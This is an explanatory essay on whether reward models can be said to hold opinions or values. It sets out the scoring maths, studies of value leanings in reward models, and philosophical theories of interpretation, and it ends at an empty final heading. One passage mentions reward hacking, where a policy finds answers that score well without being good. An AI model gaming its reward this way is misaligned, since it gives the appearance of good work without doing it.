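# When is it legitimate to say that a reward model holds opinions or values?

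## What a reward model is and what its scores mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to indicate how preferable the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the last few years researchers have started to study reward models in their own right, and they often describe their results in words that ordinarily apply to people, such as that a reward model values love over freedom or has political opinions. It is not obvious what would make such a description true of a network that outputs only a number.

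The sentence about love and freedom paraphrases a finding by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, that reward models built on Google's Gemma language models favour words like "love" and those built on Meta's Llama favour words like "freedom". People who use a chatbot interact only with the policy, the language model trained to get high scores from the reward model, so a bias in the scores can show up in the chatbot's answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, criticize the field for treating reward models as disposable intermediaries, although their distortions could pass into language models that millions of people use.

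### From comparisons to a score

Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text and usually to follow instructions. A language model's final layer normally turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). They replace that layer with a much smaller one, the head, which turns the internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The rest of the base model is still in place when training begins, so a reward model can carry traces of the text that shaped its base model.

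Raters then see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, following guidelines in which the developer tries to define aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Public collections of these comparisons are large. For their 2026 experiments, Christian and colleagues used one with about 77,000 comparisons and samples from another with about 850,000.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x,a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers a to b as

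P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a scores 2.1 and b scores 0.9, a gap of 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.77, the reward model predicts that raters will pick a about 77 times in 100. Training penalises the network by −log of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked a, the penalty is about 0.26, and the correction moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picked b, the penalty is about 1.46, and a correction more than three times as large moves the scores closer together.

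Officially, a reward model's scores for two answers are only a prediction of which one a rater would choose.

Even that prediction rests on assumptions that raters break. The formula treats each response as having one underlying quality, so someone who prefers a to b and b to c will tend to prefer a to c. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences can be circular when different attributes decide different comparisons. The scores for any one prompt are always transitive, even if the raters' preferences were not, which limits what their transitivity can prove. Nathan Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the name for the whole procedure. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences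 obey a few axioms. Lambert argues that almost none of these axioms hold for RLHF data, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

The score also doesn't show whether raters disagreed. If 70 percent of raters always choose a and 30 percent always choose b, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A single rater who chose a seven times in ten would produce the same gap, so the scores can't distinguish a divided public from a mild preference. Raheja and Pochhi report the general result that choices between pairs cannot reveal what types of rater made them.

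### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 7.1 and 5.9. The gap is still 1.2 and the prediction is still 0.77, so we cannot distinguish the two scorings from comparisons. The same is true of any other constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. In symbols, r(x,y) and r(x,y) + c(x) fit the data equally well for every function c.

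Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to "yes" on whether the state should raise the minimum wage and 1.0 to "yes" on whether it should ban handguns. These scores don't show that the model favors the wage increase more than the ban, because the two-point difference could come entirely from c(x), the constant that the training comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. An investigator can instead compare the gap between "yes" and "no" on wages with the gap between "yes" and "no" on guns, since each gap is a predicted log-odds and the constant cancels out. A trained network does settle on some constant for every prompt, and these constants may even follow a pattern, but the training comparisons did not determine them.

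Preference data also only loosely constrain the scores of responses they barely cover. Few raters, for example, have had to choose between "love" and "freedom" as complete answers to a question. The reward model's scores for such pairs are extrapolations, which the base model strongly influences. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that ten leading open reward models with similar training aims differed widely in which responses they scored highest. In the 2026 experiments, the base model's influence persisted even when reward models were trained on the same preference data with the same settings, although more data weakened it.

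### From scores to a trained policy

Policy training usually has two aims, to raise the expected score and to keep the policy close to the language model it started from. The standard measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the trainer maximises the expected score minus 1/β times this divergence, the problem has an exact solution:

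π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy answers prompt x with y, and π_base is the language model that policy training started from, which may differ from the reward model's base model. β sets how strongly the scores influence the policy. (Many papers, including the survey by Raheja and Pochhi, write r/β instead, so a larger β means less influence.) Real training only approximates this solution.

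If we divide the formula for a by the formula for b, the undetermined constant cancels again, and the odds of a against b in the trained policy equal the odds in the starting model times exp(β · gap). Suppose β is 5 and the starting model gives a and b equal probability. The trained policy is then about 400 times as likely to produce a as b if the gap is 1.2, but only about 1.6 times as likely if the gap is 0.1. Both sets of scores rank a above b, so describing a reward model only by the order of its scores leaves out much of what training acts on. The result also depends on the starting model. If b starts out a thousand times as likely as a, the trained policy still favors b by about five to two, even with a gap of 1.2.

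Raheja and Pochhi explain that without the KL penalty, the ideal policy always gives the single top-scoring response, however narrow its lead, so the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter. Many current recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes several responses to one prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Under GRPO, the effect of a gap depends on its size relative to the others in its group.

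### Scalar models, judges and implicit rewards

The network described so far is a scalar reward model. *RRC* (2026) divides the mainstream designs into scalar models, which it calls "discriminative", and generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative judge receives a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. The training software converts such verdicts into numbers. Some judges skip the reasoning and output only "A" or "B".

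An implicit reward model is not a separate network at all. Run the policy formula backwards and, under mild conditions, any two language models π₁ and π₂ define a reward that would have turned π₁ into π₂:

r(x,y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + c(x).

(Christian and colleagues print β where their own policy formula requires 1/β.) A response scores high if π₂ makes it much more likely than π₁ does, and the scores are again determined only up to a free constant. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, uses the same algebra to train a policy on comparisons without building a reward model. Attributing opinions or values is awkward here because the scores can show a lean, but there is no third system besides the two policies for it to belong to.

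In late 2026, developers rely heavily on verifiers for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Verifiers are programs or models that test whether an answer is right. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, or on rewards graded with rubrics (written lists of criteria), as a standard stage of training. Developers still use reward models for what verifiers cannot check, and the published recipes for these tasks have moved towards generative judges. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks and had the policy itself act as the judge, guided by rubrics, so that training improved both its judging and its answering. NVIDIA's October report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a generative judge that compares every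 response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 and averages its scores over separate rubrics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a generative judge with a fixed reference response. *GLM-5* (2026) mixes deterministic rules, outcome reward models and generative judges, on the grounds that the judges are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

NVIDIA said in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that it made the change because generative judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce reward hacking, where a policy finds answers that score well without being good. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), scalar models still dominate RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward models, though their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. All of this evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish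 their full training methods.

Doing well on such tests also does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing at five sizes. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed more often with a reference evaluator. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered only "A" or "B" produced policies with higher peak ratings from that same evaluator. When the judge and policy each had four billion parameters, the peak was 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, on an Elo scale like the one used to rate chess players. The evaluator was a model trained on Reddit votes, so the result concerns agreement with that model rather than human taste in stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may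 not be the cause of the difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution in predicting a policy from a reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers, such as the scores behind the sentence about love and freedom.

A scalar reward model outputs only scores, whereas a judge also writes reasons, which an interpreter may weigh or distrust. In DeepSeek's design, the reward model and the policy are the same network, so whether the reward model has values is hard to separate from whether the chatbot does.

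### What "values" can mean

Philosophers call believing, wanting and preferring propositional attitudes, meaning states directed at something that can go in a "that" clause. For example, Ana believes that the bridge is safe, and Ben would prefer that she took the ferry. An opinion here is an attitude for or against a disputed claim, such as that the state should raise the minimum wage. A value is a standing preference for one kind of thing over another that shows across many choices. Turning down one promotion to stay near family isn't enough to count as valuing family, but someone who keeps making such choices, in different circumstances and even when it means giving something up, does value it. An attribution is a statement that a system has one of these attitudes.

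On a resemblance reading, "This reward model values love over freedom" means that the model's scores resemble those of people who value love over freedom, which is a weaker claim than that the model itself holds this value. Christian and colleagues tested for such resemblance in 2025 using human data from EloEverything, a website where volunteers judge between concepts, people and things from Wikipedia. Resemblance is a weak requirement, since even a printed table of one such person's ratings would meet it.

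On a scoring reading, the sentence means that the model reliably scores love above freedom. To count as reliable, the preference has to hold when the prompt is reworded, and it should reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues accordingly used 54 variants of its prompts, half framed positively and half negatively.

On an attitude reading, the model prefers love to freedom as a person might. Anyone who defends this reading would have to say what the content of that preference is, because the model scores pieces of text, not states of the world.

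A reward model can satisfy one of these readings without satisfying the other. Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens. A model that scored "love" highest only because the word is more common would still score it highest when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. It would fail the scoring reading, even if its answers about the greatest thing matched those of people who care about love. Likewise, a model could match a group's average answers to a survey but change its answers when someone rephrased the questions. A model could also score love above freedom under every rewording, and reverse that order when the prompt asked for the opposite, yet score family and friendship so low that its scores as a whole didn't resemble those of anyone who values love. Whether reliable scoring could ever amount to an attitude depends on what attitudes are. Interpretationists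 hold that a system has an attitude if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Representationalists also require an inner state with the right content and the right role in the system.

The scoring reading is enough for some purposes. The policy formula contains r but no term for an attitude, so a developer who knew the scores of all the relevant responses could work out how they would push the policy without settling any philosophical question. But nobody has all those scores. A person who values love over freedom will predictably take certain views of emigration, boarding schools and prenuptial agreements, which no list of one-word answers covers. Someone who attributes that value to a reward model has reason to make the same sort of prediction about prompts that nobody has tried.

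## How researchers read opinions and values off reward scores

Researchers cannot score every possible answer with a reward model, so they choose a set of answers, score them and describe the pattern in words such as "opinion" and "value". Of three studies from 2025, one compared scores with opinion polls, one scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the same question, and one scored pairs of replies that lean towards opposite values. Their findings about what reward models favour are not very consistent with each other.

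### Comparing scores with opinion polls

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, set out to measure the "opinions, attitudes, and values" of seven open reward models. The human answers came from two datasets, OpinionQA and PRISM. OpinionQA has 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans, with results for 60 demographic groups. PRISM contains people's conversations with language models, along with feedback on the responses and details such as each person's age and religion. Reward models are easier to poll than chatbots because they return a score for any answer, whereas a chatbot may refuse a question or give an answer that isn't on the list.

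Each prompt contained the question and the list of options, followed by one option as the answer. Elle scored every option this way, then turned the scores into shares with a softmax:

share of option a = exp(r(x,a)) / Σ exp(r(x,c)), where the sum runs over all options c.

Elle calls these shares the reward model's opinion distribution and compares them with the shares of people who chose each option. The alignment between the two is the average, over all questions, of

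1 − D/D*,

where D is the distance between the two distributions and D* is the largest distance possible. A perfect match scores 1. For OpinionQA, where the options run in order from, say, "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", D is the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much of one distribution would have to move to produce the other, and how many steps. For PRISM it is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

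On PRISM, alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. On OpinionQA, the rankings of which groups each of the seven models matched best were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for ethnic groups (0.30). The closest matches were people from the American South with less formal education.

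*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses the same softmax to model how a rater picks one answer from several, and with two answers it becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. So if a reward model learned from comparisons in the usual way, its shares predict how raters would vote on the best response. Survey respondents were instead giving their own views. For example, Pew asked them how likely it is that robots or computers will do "the type of work that you do" within 30 years. A rater could find "Definitely happen" a sensible reply from a chatbot, whatever they expect for their own job.

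The shares also depend on the scale of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores changes the shares to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, although the ranking stays the same. If a model keeps to the Bradley-Terry scale, this difference is meaningful, because the doubled scores predict more lopsided votes. But released reward models differ greatly in scale. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The average gap per occupation was 0.002 for one reward model and about 27 for another. A softmax turns the first gap into an almost even split and the second into near-certainty, so they refuse to compare score gaps across models. Neither model was among Elle's seven, but the range from 0.732 to 0.930 could partly reflect scale too.

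Small gaps between scores are a problem because they produce nearly equal shares, which resemble those of any group whose members disagree. For example, on a question with four ordered options, group A might split 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, and group B 70, 20, 10 and 0. A reward model that gives every option the same score favours none of them and has a share of 25 percent for each. By Elle's metric, its alignment is still 0.93 with group A and 0.63 with group B.

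In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 language models. The models tended to pick the option labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to cancel this out, the answers of models without instruction training were spread almost evenly across the options, and nearly all models seemed most "aligned" with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The pattern held on the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, where the poorest income group had the most evenly spread answers. Elle's reward models also matched people with incomes under $30,000 comparatively well.

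Flatness might also explain why the seven models rank the groups in the same order, since any flat distribution ranks them the same way. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied language models choosing between lettered options, and reward models that score each option separately may behave differently. Putting a uniform distribution through Elle's metric would be an easy test. If the groups came out in much the same order, the match with less educated Southerners would reflect how Southerners answer surveys rather than the models' opinions.

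Elle also tried to shift the scores by adding demographic information to the prompt, as a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of some group, or a survey question with its answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but close to zero (effect sizes of 0.064 to 0.148), and most models matched a group better without the extra text. This suggests that the reward models make little use of the added information. It isn't evidence that they hold firm opinions, because a person with firm opinions can still say how a Southern Baptist would probably answer.

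Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and all seven models come from work published in 2023, so the results describe an older generation. The main experiments used only one question format. Elle checked 265 combinations of model, context and format, but only on the survey question about robots, and found no significant change in how the models ranked the options. However, the shares depend on the gaps between scores, which can change while the ranking stays the same. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pronoun test, adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed 9 to 32 percent of individual decisions, depending on the model. One popular reward model scored the male version higher in about 73 percent of pairs without the instruction and about 61 percent with it.

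### Do only rankings matter?

Elle gives more weight to the order of the groups than to the absolute figures, arguing that preference learning depends only on rankings, so any two reward models that rank answers the same way would produce the same trained policy. If that were right, there would be much less reason to worry about scale.

In the standard procedure, the trained policy depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, as the formula in the previous section shows. If β is 1 and the starting model gives every option equal probability, that formula becomes Elle's softmax. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 would then raise the trained policy's chance of giving the top-scoring answer from 67 to 87 percent.

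A developer could cancel the doubling by halving β, and GRPO cancels it automatically when it divides by the spread of the scores. Neither cancels an uneven change to the gaps between scores. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 keep the original order, but with β at 1 the policy gives the first answer 49 percent of the time and the second 44 percent.

Other work also suggests that training depends on more than the order in which a reward model ranks answers. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms the rewards without changing the order of the answers or the rest of the training procedure. This would be pointless if only the order mattered. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, however accurately a reward model ranks responses, training is slow if its scores vary too little across the responses of the language model being trained.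 The same reward model can therefore work well for one language model and badly for another.

Elle's claim holds for some procedures. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a calibrated reward that amounts to a response's percentile among the responses the starting model would give. Stretching or squeezing the original scores doesn't change these percentiles as long as the order stays the same, so a developer who trains on percentiles can ignore the gaps between scores. But an investigator who doesn't know how a developer will use the reward model still has to take the gaps into account.

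The argument also confuses two rankings. Training on percentiles depends on the order of the answers, whereas Elle's main result is an order of demographic groups, and the order of the answers does not determine the order of the groups. Suppose group C splits 67, 24 and 9 percent over three options and group D splits 87, 12 and 1. If a softmax converts scores to probabilities, a reward model that scores the options 2, 1 and 0 matches C almost exactly. Doubling the scores keeps the answers in the same order, but the model then matches D instead.

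### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Christian and colleagues (2025) did not use the softmax. They chose a question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply, so they did not have to select the answers themselves. The vocabulary had about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama. The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

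The contrast between love and freedom comes from two of these models, which share a developer. The Gemma-based model scores variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model ranks "freedom" first and also ranks "opportunity" and "discovery" high. Christian and colleagues write that this second list gives a "more individualistic, active picture of human value".

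The scores are closer than the picture suggests. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores 3.36 and "LOVE" scores 3.25. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap predicts that raters would choose "freedom" about 53 times in 100. Lower-case "love" scores 2.28, which raises the prediction to about 75 in 100, so how strongly this model favours freedom over love depends on capitalisation.

The researchers learned more by changing the question. When they asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, words with negative meanings scored higher, as they should if the scores follow the meaning of the question. But many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder" and non-committal replies such as "depends". If the scores measured only how good each thing is, tokens that scored well on one question would score badly on the other, so the scores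 also reflect whether a word is a suitable reply.

Scores also vary with word frequency. Common words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the first two results. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They compare this pattern to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have encountered often. They also suggest a plainer explanation, that the base model gives common words high probability and this carries over into the scores.

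To compare the models' rankings with human ones, they used about 7,500 items from EloEverything, where some 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair alike and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or agreement on about 64 or 65 pairs in 100. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 77 pairs in 100. The human users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The users saw pictures and answered a vaguer question, "Which do you rank higher?", so some of their disagreement with the models comes from the difference in tasks.

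The largest discrepancies between the human and model rankings include words for groups of people, some of them ranked in a way we would call contempt in a person. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th in the models' rankings, near the bottom. In the search over single tokens, "homosexuals" was among the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring answers.

But if the model held these groups in contempt, these words should score well as answers to the question about the worst thing, and there is some evidence that they don't. Christian and colleagues also used an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to find short sequences with extreme scores. In the small Gemma-based model, the word "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. This better fits their explanation, which is that training examples that mention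 minorities are often abusive and raters reject them, so the model learns to score the words low wherever they appear. A policy trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups at all, which would be a different harm from hostility.

### Replies that differ in their values

Scores for single words don't show what a reward model would favour in an ordinary conversation. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on longer replies. It draws on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. Ten of the survey's questions place a respondent on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put more weight on quality of life.

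The researchers matched 24 survey statements to prompts that real users had written for PRISM. For each prompt, the language model GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite sides of the statement without mentioning it. Further versions of each reply differed in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Human checkers judged 98.6 percent of a sample valid.

The study mainly tested whether reward models can adapt to a user. It combined 18 value profiles, taken from real survey respondents, with 16 combinations of style preferences to make 288 simulated users. Crossing these users with the prompts, four dimensions of style and six types of comparison gives 165,888 pairs, but the pairs cover just 24 topics, and only ten of those are used for the map. With a user's full profile in the prompt, the best scorer chose the right reply about 75 percent of the time. With only the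 relevant parts of the profile, accuracy was above 99 percent.

When no profile is given, any consistent lean comes from the scorer. All six scorers tended to choose replies that gave God little importance, showed little national pride, favoured less respect for authority and put quality of life before security. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Ghate and colleagues placed each scorer on the map using the same method as for survey respondents, and described an overall lean towards secular, self-expressive values.

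Only two of the six are trained reward models, both from the developer Skywork. The other four are general-purpose language models told to act as judges. Including them makes sense because developers now use such judges to produce rewards, but a lean in GPT-4.1 Mini is evidence about how a chatbot behaves when used as a judge.

Most of the scorers also gave longer replies higher scores, but the researchers varied style separately from values, so length alone can't explain the secular lean. The lean could still reflect a preference about how assistants should talk. A devout rater might find it odd for a chatbot to profess faith, and score the secular reply higher for that reason. The two replies also weren't always opposites. Ghate and colleagues mention that on abortion, for example, the reply that fits a value less well may only be more neutral. A scorer that gives neutral replies higher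 scores would then seem to take a side.

Some of the survey's questions make little sense for a reward model. The study reports that the reward models moderately agree on low life satisfaction. A person giving that answer would be describing their own life, but the reward models' result can only mean that replies with a less contented outlook scored higher.

### Where the three pictures conflict

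Elle's finding that reward models match less educated people from the American South may be compatible with findings of strong secular leanings, even though the South is comparatively religious. None of Elle's seven models appears in the other two studies, and the measurements differ too. Elle averages over 493 questions on every subject Pew asks about, and an average can hide opposite tendencies. For example, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that one Skywork reward model looked almost neutral about stereotypes overall because it favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and jobs and avoided stereotypical ones about race and religion. Elle's models could likewise match Southerners well on average and still score secular answers higher on questions about religion.

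The two findings conflict only if both are read as claims about what reward models value. Elle found that the softmax shares of seven older models are closer to the answers of some groups than to those of others, which supports only the resemblance reading. Ghate and colleagues found that six scorers, two of them trained reward models, usually gave the higher score to the more secular of two GPT-4o replies, which supports a scoring reading for the topics they tested.

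The studies also disagree about how much reward models have in common. Elle emphasises that the models rank groups in a similar order, while Christian and colleagues emphasise how far models with similar aims diverge. A correlation of 0.67 between orders of groups and a τ of 0.55 between orders of concepts are compatible, partly because they are different statistics about different lists. But a reader might conclude from the first that reward models as a class share a social outlook, while the second is a reason to attribute opinions or values to only one model at a time. The single-word method supports even those attributions only for the prompts and words tested.

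Elle found that naming a user's demographic group had almost no effect, whereas Ghate and colleagues found that a profile of the user's values or style raised accuracy by about 12 points on average. Their value profiles contained around 200 statements, which is far more information than "I was born as a female". When a user's values and style pointed to different replies and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the scorers followed style about 33 points more often than values. So even when the context changes the scores, much of the change is about how a reply sounds.

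Two tests of the same supposed attitude can give opposite results for the same model. The reward model with a gap of 0.002 in the pronoun test looks free of gender bias on that test. But when Ghazaryan and Dönmez had it score stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of the same sentences, it showed the strongest lean towards gender stereotypes of the five models they examined closely. An investigator who ran only one of these tests would have reported that the model was biased or unbiased depending on which test they chose.

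All three methods assume that the text means the same to the reward model as to an English reader, and none is designed to test this. Ranking "freedom" above "love" shows a preference for freedom only if the model takes the word to mean freedom and the question to ask what is greatest. The scores change when the question asks for the worst thing, which is evidence that it does, at least roughly. But "Jews" scores low under both questions, which is evidence that for some words it may not. Researchers have to use the same scores to work out both what the texts mean to the model and what the model favours.

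## Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Philosophers of language call this two-sided problem radical interpretation. The task is to work out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from evidence that presupposes none of them. Some also concluded that a subject has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation assigns to it. On this view, a reward model values freedom if the best interpretation of everything it does includes that value, and no further fact could make that interpretation wrong.

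### Translating from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a remote people without a dictionary, an interpreter or any knowledge of a related language. The linguist can observe which sentences people assent to and what they can see at the time. If they assent to "Gavagai!" when a rabbit runs past and dissent when there is no rabbit, the sentence probably has something to do with rabbits. The linguist can also find logical words early on. A word that turns assent into dissent whenever someone adds it to a sentence is a good candidate for "not".

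That rule assumes that the speakers don't routinely accept contradictions. Quine defended this assumption by arguing that "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas (2023) compares his argument to Hume's about miracles. A translator with two unlikely explanations should choose the more likely one, and a mistake in the translation is more likely than a whole people believing that it both is and isn't raining.

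Quine noted the similarity to what N. L. Wilson called the principle of charity in 1959. Wilson imagined a man named Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar", among them that Caesar conquered Gaul and crossed the Rubicon. Four of the statements are true of one man, and the fifth, that Caesar married Boudica, is true of another. Wilson takes "Caesar" to refer to the person who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true.

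Donald Davidson turned charity into a general method in his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation". Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet." If we knew what he believed about the weather, we could guess what the sentence means, and if we knew what it means, we could tell what he believes, but at the start we know neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle that Davidson breaks by holding one of the two factors steady. His interpreter begins with the sentences Kurt holds true, since we can often tell that someone is sincerely asserting something without knowing what it means. The interpreter then assumes that Kurt is mostly right. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise, the interpreter concludes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. After interpreting enough sentences this way, the interpreter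 can go back and find the ones Kurt is wrong about.

Davidson argued that interpretation requires charity, because we would have no reason to treat something as having beliefs at all if it showed no tendency to get things right. He also held that each belief depends on many others. In Siantonas's example, someone says there is milk in the fridge. If this person didn't believe that there was a fridge in the house, or that fridges are cold, we would have little reason to think they were talking about a fridge.

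### Karl and the six principles

In *Radical Interpretation*, a reply to Davidson's paper of the same title, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how all of this would have differed in other circumstances. The task is to work out what Karl believes and desires, both as we would express it and as he would, and what his sentences mean. Lewis's question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he didn't intend the exercise as a practical method.

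He answers that six principles constrain the solution. The principle of charity requires an interpretation on which Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had. Under the rationalization principle, his attitudes must also give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should be the option with the highest expected utility according to his own beliefs and desires.

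The other principles concern language. The principle of truthfulness requires Karl's attitudes to fit a convention of truthful speech. For example, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should expect the same of the people he talks to. Generativity requires a finite and preferably simple set of rules that gives the meanings of all his sentences. The manifestation principle requires that what he is disposed to say normally reveal what he believes. The triangle principle requires his attitudes to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis expected no interpretation to satisfy every principle perfectly, so the best one balances them.

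Lewis took these principles from common sense and argued that they define what beliefs, desires and meanings are, so that something is Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to them. This claim is the core of the case for interpretationism. We learn what a belief is by learning how beliefs respond to evidence and combine with desires to produce actions. If an interpretation gets all of that right for everything Karl does and would do, a sceptic who insists that he believes something else has to explain what more believing it would involve. Davidson (2004) argues similarly in *Problems of Rationality* that interpreters who rely on their own standards can still be objective, because we have no independent idea of beliefs and desires against which to check the best interpretation.

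Davidson also compares interpretation to measuring length. When we assign lengths to objects, we assume that "longer than" is transitive. If it weren't, we couldn't assign lengths. In the same way, he thinks, we can assign beliefs and desires only to something whose behaviour is largely rational, although he allows for lapses. Transitivity is too easy a test for reward models because they pass it automatically.

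### Agreement and understandable error

In its crude form, the principle of charity asks the interpreter to maximise agreement with their own beliefs. This goes wrong when the subject has good reasons to be mistaken. Suppose the day is grey but dry, and Kurt, standing some distance from a window with condensation running down it, says "Es regnet." Maximising agreement would favour the translation "The window is wet" over "It is raining", because we know it is dry. But most of us would also have thought it was raining if we had been standing where Kurt was.

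Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). The interpreter asks what a person would think in the subject's position, rather than what is true. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* quotes Daniel Dennett's formulation, on which we attribute "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Siantonas makes a related criticism of Davidson. Davidson doubted that anyone had ever really believed the Earth was flat, because people so wrong about the Earth might not be thinking about the Earth at all. Siantonas replies that believing in a flat Earth was not especially unreasonable before there was good evidence against it, so we have no reason to doubt that people believed it.

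Lewis's improved version of charity is close to Grandy's principle. It requires that some single method of learning would lead from our evidence to approximately our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to approximately his. Likewise, some single set of basic values should produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his. Lewis says "approximately" because upbringing can also change people's methods of learning and their basic values, such as whether Karl likes raw eel.

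The choice between agreement and humanity can affect which attitudes an auditor attributes to a reward model. One reward model's lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions included the word "Jews". An auditor who maximised agreement would avoid attributing contempt because contempt for Jews is wrong. An auditor who followed the principle of humanity would look at the training data. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model had met the word mostly in abusive texts that raters rejected, and someone with that experience might come to treat the word as a sign of a bad reply. Both auditors would therefore avoid attributing contempt. If raters had rewarded insults, however, the principle of humanity would support attributing contempt, while the principle of agreement would still count against it.

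It is hard to say what "in those circumstances" means for a network that has only received text. Lewis's version requires less imagination, because the auditor only has to find a method of learning and a set of values that the model could share with us. But adjusting a network's weights may not resemble any method by which people learn from evidence.

### Reward models as subjects

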